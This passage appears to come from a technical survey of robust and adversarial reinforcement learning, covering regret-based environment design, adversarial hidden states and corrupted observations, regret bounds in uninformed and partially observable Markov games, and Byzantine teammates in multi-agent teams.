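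The argument for regret is strongest when no policy can succeed in some settings. If we add a third setting in which a wall blocks the robot, every policy earns 0 there. The worst return is then 0 for all three policies, so a worst-case objective does not distinguish between them, and an adversary that minimises return can build the wall every time, leaving the agent with nothing to learn. Every policy has zero regret in the setting with the wall, so an adversary that maximises regret avoids it.

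The argument for maximizing the worst-case return is that a low return may be unacceptable even if no policy could have done much better. If any return below 3 means a broken robot, the designer wants it to crawl. Regret also depends on options that the agent rejects. Suppose the robot could also skate, earning 11 on ice and 0 on a dry floor. The largest regrets become 11 for running, 9 for walking, 8 for crawling and 13 for skating, so a robot that must pick one policy to minimize its largest regret switches from walking to crawling. Adding skating doesn't change which policy has the best average return or the best worst-case return.

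Maximizing the worst-case return and minimizing the maximum regret lead to the same policy when the best achievable return is the same in every setting. In the two-environment game, the best achievable return is 10 in both environments, so regret is 10 minus the return. The policy that guarantees a return of at least 9.5 therefore also has the smallest possible maximum regret, 0.5.

### PAIRED and its successors

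Computing regret requires the best return for each setting, which is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), by Michael Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, a generator proposes a setting, and two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, attempt it. The generator and the antagonist receive the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist is trained to reduce that difference. The generator therefore gains nothing from a maze that neither agent can solve. As the protagonist masters simple mazes, the generator has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED agents transferred better to unfamiliar environments than agents trained by domain randomisation or against a return-minimising adversary.

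*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the result that the agent can solve every solvable setting if training reaches an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions. A case without randomness shows why the reward conditions matter. Suppose a success earns between 8 and 10, a failure earns between 0 and 1, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 2. A policy that fails in a solvable setting has a regret of at least 7 there, so it cannot minimise the largest regret.

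When settings are hidden, the assumption that one policy succeeds in every environment can fail. If the two-environment game lasts a single step, L solves one environment and R solves the other, but no policy solves both. The lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve is then ½.

The guarantee also assumes exact regret. Later methods often drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own results. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) and *TRACED* (2025) describe one such estimate, the positive value loss, which the method PLR⊥ uses to decide which settings to repeat:

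$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the amount by which step $k$ turned out better than the critic predicted, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A high score means the agent did better than expected, which suggests it still has something to learn. Another estimate compares the critic's predictions with the highest return the agent has achieved in that setting.

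If the agent has always failed in a solvable setting and the critic has learned to expect failure, both estimates are close to zero, just as they are for an impossible setting. PAIRED has the same problem when the antagonist fails too. PAIRED also proved hard to train, but *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved its performance to match PLR⊥ and a related method, ACCEL, on car racing, mazes and a two-legged walker. One of the paper's changes was to reward the learners for keeping their choices varied.

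### Battleship with an adversary that hides the ships

*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies an adversary that acts only once, by choosing the distribution of a hidden starting state. This setting is an adversarial-belief POMDP, which Bovy and colleagues had already defined, although Ahuja does not cite them. The paper tests it with the game Battleship, in which the adversary places the ships and the agent tries to sink them all in as few shots as possible.

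Ahuja's main theorem is a saddle-point condition like the one for robust POMDPs:

$$\min_\mu\max_\rho V(\mu,\rho)=\max_\rho\min_\mu V(\mu,\rho),$$

where μ is a mixture of deterministic policies with memory, ρ is a distribution over ship layouts, and $V$ is the expected number of shots. The agent again has only finitely many deterministic policies, and here John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem is enough for the proof. Ahuja accepts that the existence of such equilibria is not new.

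The experiments first compare three agents, each trained for two million steps. One agent trained on uniformly random layouts, another on a fixed mixture of layout types, and a third on alternating blocks of uniform and spread-out layouts. The table adds three scripted players and gives the average number of shots, so lower is better.

| Player | Uniform layouts | Spread-out layouts | Difference |
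|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on uniform layouts | 90.00 | 100.33 | 10.33 |
| Trained on a fixed mixture | 91.33 | 94.47 | 3.13 |
| Trained on alternating blocks | 93.33 | 84.44 | −8.89 |
| Random shots | 96.0 | 95.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability map | 44.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Sampled beliefs about layouts | 48.2 | 51.1 | 2.9 |

Ahuja's main result is the drop in the difference from 10.3 to 3.1 shots, but one of the figures behind it must be wrong. The average of 100.33 shots is higher than the 100.00 that the paper gives for the worst tenth of the same games, which is impossible because the worst games are the ones that take the most shots. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) also gives the maximum length of a game as 100 shots, one for each cell of the usual board, and the average exceeds that too.

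The difference is a poor measure of robustness because a player can make it small by playing equally badly everywhere. Firing at random, for example, gives a difference of −0.5. The agent trained on alternating blocks does best of the three learners when each is judged by the worse of its two averages, with 93.33 against 94.47 for the fixed mixture. However, it had trained on the spread-out layouts used in the test.

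All three learners were barely better than random on uniform layouts, while the probability map, which selects the cell most likely to hold a ship, needed half as many shots. The learners' networks had no memory, but their input was a board showing every past hit and miss. The probability map uses much the same record, so missing information probably explains little of the difference. The training objective may explain more. Ahuja trained with γ = 0.99, which makes the ninetieth shot count only 0.41 times as much as the first, whereas the evaluation counts every shot equally.

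In the second set of experiments, the adversary also learned. It trained against the frozen agent for 50,000 steps, and then the agent trained for a million steps on an equal mixture of the adversary's layouts and uniform ones. Ahuja ran three rounds of this from each of three random seeds. An optimal adversary would do at least as much harm as uniform layouts, because it could choose those. In four of the nine rounds the trained adversary did less harm than uniform layouts, so in those rounds it had not learned to respond optimally.

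Ahuja attributes this to too little training. In the follow-up test, raising the adversary's budget to 200,000 steps changed its extra harm in one round from −1.42 shots to +0.10. The test was a single run, with 50 games on the adversary's layouts and 100 on uniform ones. Scripted players' scores vary by about 4 to 9 shots from game to game. Variation of that size would give the measured harm a standard error of about 0.7 to 1.6 shots, so +0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. Ahuja's 95% confidence bound, which makes no assumption about the variation, allows an error of about 36 shots.

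A smaller result in this single-author preprint may be more useful to people who randomise simulators. Suppose an agent sees the first of two hidden bits and guesses that the second is the same. The guess is always right if the bits always match and always wrong if they always differ, even though each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. Testing a policy over the right range of each parameter can therefore miss a harmful combination, such as a high mass that occurs only with low friction.

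### An adversary that corrupts what the agent sees

An adversary can also falsify the agent's observations without changing the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with an error in its GPS position. In the paper's model, the adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the agent some state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the environment transitions from $s$.

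For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,].$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, so value iteration can evaluate any given stationary policy. But Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no stationary policy, random or deterministic, that is at least as good as every other in every state.

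The two-environment game shows why. Suppose ψ stays fixed and the agent sees a display that is supposed to show ψ but that the adversary can falsify at every step. A stationary agent plays L with probability $x$ when the display shows 1 and $y$ when it shows 2. The adversary chooses the more harmful display, so the agent earns $10\min(x,y)$ if ψ = 1 and $10\,(1-\max(x,y))$ if ψ = 2. An agent that trusts the display ($x=1$, $y=0$) earns 0 in both cases. Always playing L earns 10 if ψ = 1 but 0 if ψ = 2, and always playing R does the reverse. As in the original game, no stationary policy is best for both values of ψ.

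A planner can't find an optimal policy by maximising the right-hand side over π separately in each state. This update is also a contraction and converges to 10 in both states, but it chooses "always L" when ψ = 1 and "always R" when ψ = 2, and the agent doesn't know which state it is in. The limit is therefore too high. This is worse for a designer who relies on it than the result on non-rectangular uncertainty sets, where the robust update converged to a value that was too low.

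*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding results for teams of agents. An equation of this kind has exactly one solution, but an equilibrium that holds in every state may not exist. The paper proposes maximising the worst-case value averaged over starting states, and proves that a policy that does so always exists. In the game with the display and equal odds on ψ, that average is at most 5, and any policy that ignores the display achieves 5. "Always L" is one such policy, so this criterion does not protect the agent in each environment separately.

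Zhang and colleagues' practical remedy is to penalise policies whose action probabilities change much when the observation changes a little. They prove that an adversary can lower the value by at most α times the largest such change, where

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 19,802, but no loss can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if action probabilities change by less than about 0.005. The bound motivates the penalty but doesn't give a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues still report large gains in robustness in experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.

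A different approach trains the agent and the adversary in turn, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). While the adversary stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, so memory can help. *Admissable* (2026) trains against an adversary that hides one feature of the state for a whole episode. The adversary picks the feature at random, favoring features whose absence has recently done more harm. It doesn't always hide the feature whose absence does the most harm, because that was expected to make training unstable and make the agent forget how to cope when other features are missing.

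### What memory adds when observations are false

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) claims that an equilibrium does exist under certain conditions, mainly that all agents share one reward and that, in any true state, each of the adversary's actions produces a different false state. The game with the display appears to be a counterexample. It meets both of these conditions, because it has one agent and the adversary's two actions, leaving the display alone and switching it, produce different readings. The paper's definition of equilibrium requires that no player can gain by deviating in any true state. An agent can earn 10 under ψ = 1 by always playing L, and 10 under ψ = 2 by always playing R, so an equilibrium policy would have to earn 10 in both cases whatever the display shows, and no policy does. The paper's contraction result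 is correct, but existence seems to need a further condition.

The test game used by He and colleagues does have an equilibrium. Two players each choose action 0 or 1. In one state, both earn 1 if their actions match, and in the other, both earn 1 if their actions differ. The state changes only after a reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the game is worth 100 to players who see the state. When adversaries can falsify what each player sees, everyone chooses at random at the equilibrium He and colleagues give, and the game is worth 50. Their Q-learning method reached 49.99.

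Players with memory can do far better. If one player always chooses 1, the other faces the same problem as the agent in Singh and colleagues' example, and alternating between 0 and 1 loses at most the first reward. The pair therefore earns at least 99 whatever the adversaries do, because neither player uses the false observations.

He et al. also tested memory in larger games with moving agents, but gave their policies only the last four corrupted observations, not past actions or rewards. The table shows the mean reward per episode over ten runs, with the variance after the ± sign. A higher mean is better.

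| Task | Last four observations | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | −52.83 ± 1.51 | −54.75 ± 3.03 |
| Cooperative navigation | −208.19 ± 1.68 | −210.41 ± 1.13 |
| Physical deception | 7.72 ± 0.33 | 5.71 ± 0.19 |
| Keep away | −20.69 ± 0.09 | −21.18 ± 0.14 |
| Predator and prey | 7.10 ± 0.17 | 6.12 ± 0.24 |

Memory helped in all five tasks, with gains ranging from 0.49 in keep away to 2.22 in cooperative navigation. Each gain is more than 2.8 times its standard error. In the two-player game, this kind of memory would not let a player alternate, because a player that sees only falsified states cannot tell which action it took last. Adding past actions to the input, as Zouitine and colleagues did for their Stacked agents, would be a simple way to test whether larger gains are possible.

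## Learning from play against an unseen opponent

Planners for one-sided games start from a known model. An agent without a model has to learn from repeated episodes, and in the cases below it knows neither how the environment responds nor what strategy its opponent follows. Researchers judge such an agent by its regret, which is a benchmark's return minus the agent's own, summed over all episodes. (The minimax regret used to choose training environments compared a single policy with the best one for each setting.) If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, the average regret per episode goes to zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt K$ averages 0.01 per episode after 10,000 episodes. A regret bound can hold even when learning has no fixed point, because it does not require the agent's policy to converge.

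### What the agent's return is compared with

Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's expected return in an episode of $H$ steps, and let $\pi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the two players' policies in episode $k$. External regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy against the strategies the opponent actually used:

$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V(\pi,\sigma_k)-V(\pi_k,\sigma_k)\big].$$

Nash-value regret uses a lower benchmark, the worst-case value $V^*=\max_\pi\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma)$. Policy regret takes into account that a different policy would have drawn a different response. If $R(\pi)$ is the strategy the opponent settles on when the agent keeps playing π, policy regret is

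$$\max_\pi\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V(\pi,R(\pi))-V(\pi_k,\sigma_k)\big].$$

Suppose a shop sets a high or low price each day, and a rival copies the shop's price from the day before. The shop earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. It earns 4 if only its own price is low and 0 if only the rival's is low. If the shop always charges the low price, it earns 1 a day from the second day on. Its external regret is zero, because the low price is the best reply to a rival who charges the low price. But its policy regret grows by 2 a day, because if it always charged the high price, the rival would too, and the shop would earn 3 a day.

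### A visible state and hidden opponent actions

In an uninformed Markov game the agent sees the state and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. The pendulum whose mass an adversary can change at every step fits this description. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that external regret in such games can be at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\},$$

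so an agent may learn almost nothing useful until it has played about $2^H$ episodes. For $H=30$ that is a billion.

The construction works like a combination lock. Each step has two states, one on the right track and one off it, and the opponent randomly chooses which is which in every episode. The agent stays on track only if it takes the correct action for the state it sees, and it earns a reward only if it stays on track to the end. The rule for the correct actions never changes, so one fixed policy earns the reward in every episode. The states the agent sees look uniformly random whether or not it is on track, so only the final reward carries information, and the agent has to guess all $H$ parts of the rule at once to get it.

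The opponent in this construction controls the transitions and rewards, so it could withhold the reward altogether. The lock therefore does not rule out low Nash-value regret. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose Nash-value regret grows as $K^{2/3}$, however many actions the opponent has. The algorithm keeps a value estimate and a set of action probabilities for each state and step. It does not learn the transition model, because no amount of data can determine it while the opponent's actions stay hidden.

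The weaker benchmark understates what an agent can guarantee when the hidden parameter changes slowly. In a ten-step version of the two-environment game, without discounting and with the adversary choosing ψ once per episode, an agent that remembers its first reward can guarantee 9.5 per episode. The Nash value is only 5, because it is calculated for an adversary that can change ψ at every step. An agent with no Nash-value regret may therefore earn little more than half of what it could guarantee.

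*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) raises the benchmark by restricting the imagined opponent. At each state, that opponent may use only the action probabilities that the real one used there in some episode. The resulting "empirical Nash-value regret" equals external regret when the opponent never changes its policy. The paper's algorithm achieves a bound of order

$$\min\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\},$$

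where $C$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary and $L$ counts how often they change. A steady opponent gives $\sqrt K$, but one that varies as much as possible gives $K^{2/3}$ again. Over a million episodes, that is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* why the regret of this kind of algorithm doesn't fall below about $K^{2/3}$. Suppose a state late in the episode has zero loss for 990,000 episodes, and then the opponent makes its loss 1 in each of the last 10,000. An algorithm that values the state by its running average still estimates the loss at only 0.01 at the end. Over those 10,000 episodes, it passes a total estimated loss of about 50 back to earlier steps, when the true total is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster shortens this lag but makes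 the estimates noisier. If the algorithm restarts every $W$ episodes, the lag adds about $W$ to the regret and the noise adds about $K/\sqrt W$. The best choice, $W=K^{2/3}$, makes both terms $K^{2/3}$.

Their own algorithm achieves a regret of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors, against any opponent that commits to a policy for each episode. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of the agent's actions. The algorithm lists every possible table of state values on a fine grid and learns a separate action rule for each table. After each episode, it lowers the weight of tables whose predictions at successive steps don't fit the observed losses. When it acts, it mixes the rules with weights that vary by state. It chooses these weights to work for every transition model the hidden opponent might induce, which limits the gap between the single-step value estimates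 and the loss over the whole episode.

The result shows that the data are sufficient, but the computation is out of reach. With two states at each of five steps and 1,000 episodes, the list already holds about $6\times10^{26}$ tables. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the bound is open. (The paper discloses that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced parts of its algorithm and proofs, which the authors reviewed.)

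### Observations that reveal enough about the state

If the state is hidden too, the agent's observations may contain no information about it, and then no learning method can succeed. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, exclude such cases with a weakly revealing condition. A game is α-weakly revealing if, at every step, the matrix of observation probabilities, with one column per hidden state, has a smallest singular value of at least α. This means that if two beliefs about the state are a distance $d$ apart, the observation probabilities they imply are at least $\alpha d$ apart.

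For example, a sensor that correctly tells a light pole from a heavy one 80% of the time gives α = 0.6, while one that is right only 51% of the time gives α = 0.02. The regret bounds for this one-observation condition are proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so the bound for the less accurate sensor is 900 times larger.

A single observation cannot satisfy the condition when there are fewer possible observations than states. A multi-step version applies the same test to several consecutive observations and the actions between them. Both versions use all players' joint observations. If the adversary sees the mass, the joint observations reveal it completely, even though the agent's own observations may not reveal it at all.

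The table shows how regret grows with $K$ in the hardest games that satisfy each version. Regret is measured against an equilibrium in the first row and against the max–min value in the others.

| What the learner controls and sees | One observation is enough | Several observations are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Controls every player | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Controls one player, sees a replay of each episode | $\sqrt K$ | exponential in $H$ |
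| Controls one player, sees only its own observations | exponential in $H$ | exponential in $H$ |

The positive results come from optimistic maximum likelihood. The learner keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. When the learner controls one player, it picks the kept model with the highest max–min value, plays the policy that attains that value, and removes models that the new data make implausible. If the chosen model was too optimistic, the new data tend to reveal the error. When the learner controls every player, it computes an equilibrium from the most optimistic value of each combination of policies. The method needs only a polynomial number of episodes, but it is generally too slow to run.

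A replay shows the learner what the other players observed and did in the last episode, which is easy to record in a simulator but rarely available to a physical robot.

### Two locks

The exponential result for learners with replays comes from another combination lock, in which the opponent always repeats one action. The lock has a secret string of $H-1$ bits. The game starts in state $p_1$, and the agent stays there as long as each action matches the next bit. One wrong action moves the agent to $p_0$ permanently. The two states look identical until the last step, when $p_1$ gives a reward of 1 and $p_0$ gives 0.

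The opponent also has a second action, which moves the game from $p_1$ or $p_0$ to a matching state that the agent can recognise. If the opponent took this action, the agent could identify the hidden state from two successive observations, so the game meets the two-step condition with α = 1. But the opponent in the proof never takes it, so the agent learns only at the end whether its entire sequence was right. With $H=21$ there are just over a million sequences, and trying them one by one takes about half a million episodes on average. An agent that knew the right sequence would earn 1 in every episode.

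The multi-step condition thus guarantees that some combination of both players' actions would reveal the state, but an opponent can choose not to play its part of that combination. A learner that controls both players can choose the whole combination itself, so the positive result still holds in the setting of the table's first row.

Learners without replays face a different lock. The game starts in one of two halves, and at the end the opponent guesses which one. If it guesses correctly, the agent gets nothing. The agent always sees the state, but the opponent sees it only in certain states. The agent must find a path that avoids all of those states without knowing which they are, and there are again exponentially many paths to search, even though the opponent's strategy is fixed and the agent knows it.

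### Opponents that react to the agent's policy

Policy regret is harder to keep low than external or Nash-value regret because, unlike them, it does not take the opponent's sequence of strategies as given. Suppose the shop's rival would retaliate permanently against one of the two opening prices, and the shop could not know which. A wrong first guess would reduce the shop's profit on every later day. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts, even when the state is visible. They obtain a policy regret of order $\sqrt K$ when the opponent has bounded memory, always reacts by the same rule, and responds similarly to similar strategies.

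Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, a paper at the ICML conference, extends this rate to hidden states. The bound is

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{H\beta\,d_E\,K}+mH\log K\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It depends on several assumptions.

The opponent's strategy must be a fixed function of the agent's last $m$ policies, including the current one. For the rival who copies yesterday's price, $m=2$. After $m-1$ episodes with the same policy, the opponent's strategy stops changing, so the learner discards those episodes and learns from the ones that follow. Arora also allows memory that fades by a factor γ per episode. In that case, the learner waits about $\log(2K)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes after each policy change, which is 145 for γ = 0.9 and $K$ = one million episodes.

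The opponent's response must also be smooth. If two policies look almost the same to the opponent, its responses to them may differ by at most a constant $L$ times the difference between the policies. An exact worst-case adversary violates this assumption. In the two-environment game, it switches from ψ = 1 to ψ = 2 as soon as the probability of playing the action L rises above ½, so no finite constant $L$ is large enough. The same kind of jump left Q-learning without a fixed point. Softmax smooths the response here too, and the constant $L$ grows as the response gets sharper.

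A further assumption is a stricter revealing condition, which requires any difference between two candidate models of the environment to show up in the agent's own next κ observations with strength at least $\alpha_\kappa$, whatever policies the two players use. The lock with the secret string fails this condition for every κ shorter than the episode, because the opponent can keep the game uninformative.

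Finally, the true model must be among the candidates, and every sequence of observations must have a probability above some minimum under all of them. A constant $B_0$ limits how strongly one episode can favour one model over another. If each of 100 observations has a probability of at least 0.01, $B_0$ can be as large as 460. A deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo does not meet the minimum-probability condition unless the designer adds noise.

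The remaining constants measure how much there is to learn. β determines how far a model's log-likelihood may fall below the best before the learner rejects it, and it grows with the number of distinguishable models and with $mB_0$. The Eluder dimension $d_E$ is roughly the length of the longest series of policies in which each can still expose an error that the earlier ones missed. For finite games, Arora's bound on $d_E$ contains the term

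$$H\,|S|^2|A||B|\,|O_A|^\kappa|O_B|^\kappa,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|,|B|$ and $|O_A|,|O_B|$ are the numbers of actions and observations for the agent and the opponent. This version also assumes that the players' policies depend only on a short window of observations.

These constants can be large. With ten states, two actions and five observations for each player, κ = 2 and $H=10$, this term is 2.5 million, and the largest term in $H\beta$ that depends on the number of states is 40,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first part of the bound drops below $HK$, the most any agent could lose, only after 100 billion episodes. Arora proves that some games force a regret of order $\sqrt{d_E K}$, so the bound's dependence on $K$ and $d_E$ cannot be improved in general, but its factors of $H$ and $m$ might be.

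The algorithm is another form of optimistic maximum likelihood. It rarely changes its policy because each change requires a waiting period. It uses each policy for up to twice as many episodes as the one before, but switches sooner if the data contradict the model on which the policy is based. Arora shows that without this test, a poor policy could run for a constant fraction of all episodes.

### A teammate who may be an adversary

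In a team of robots, the hidden parameter may be which robot has failed or been taken over by an attacker. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a hidden type θ, either cooperative or adversarial, that stays fixed for the episode. An adversary chooses a compromised agent's actions at every step. The other agents share a reward, and each sees only its own observations.

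Li and colleagues distinguish two equilibrium notions. In an ex ante equilibrium, the team maximises its worst-case value averaged over the prior probabilities of the types, and keeps using those probabilities as play goes on. In an ex interim equilibrium, each agent updates its belief about the types by Bayes' rule and solves

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|h,b)}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta|h)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot|h,\theta)}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

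where $h$ is its history, $b$ its belief and $\hat\pi$ the adversary's policy. The agent can then work closely with teammates who have behaved well and guard against one who has not. Both equilibria exist in finite games, though the agents may have to randomise.

The paper states that the ex interim policy eventually does at least as well as the ex ante one, because beliefs converge to the true types. This convergence requires the adversary to behave differently from a cooperative agent. If the adversary imitates a good teammate, its actions provide no evidence of its type for a Bayesian update. The informed players in Aumann and Maschler's games sometimes gain by hiding what they know in this way. The equilibrium also averages over types, although the paper's threat model lets the attacker choose whom to compromise. A team could therefore score well on average and still do badly when one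 particular member is compromised.

The learning algorithm, a two-timescale actor-critic method, converges with probability 1 under the assumptions of stochastic approximation theory. Standard results of this type require step sizes that shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. One learner's steps must also become negligible relative to the other's, so that the faster learner can treat the slower one as fixed. The two-environment game shows why the steps must shrink. If the adversary always replies at once and the agent changes its probability of L by 0.1 each time, that probability can alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 forever. With shrinking steps, it approaches ½. Neural networks trained with constant step sizes do not meet these conditions.

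Li and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and battles in the video game StarCraft II, with at most one compromised agent per episode. They trained the team with access to the full state, then froze its policy and attacked it. They report that the method beat earlier robust methods by large margins against adversaries trained to exploit it, teammates acting at random, corrupted observations and attacks transferred from other teams. In StarCraft II, the agents also learned to coordinate their movements in detail while under attack. As with the simulated robots, scores against trained attackers do not guarantee worst-case performance.
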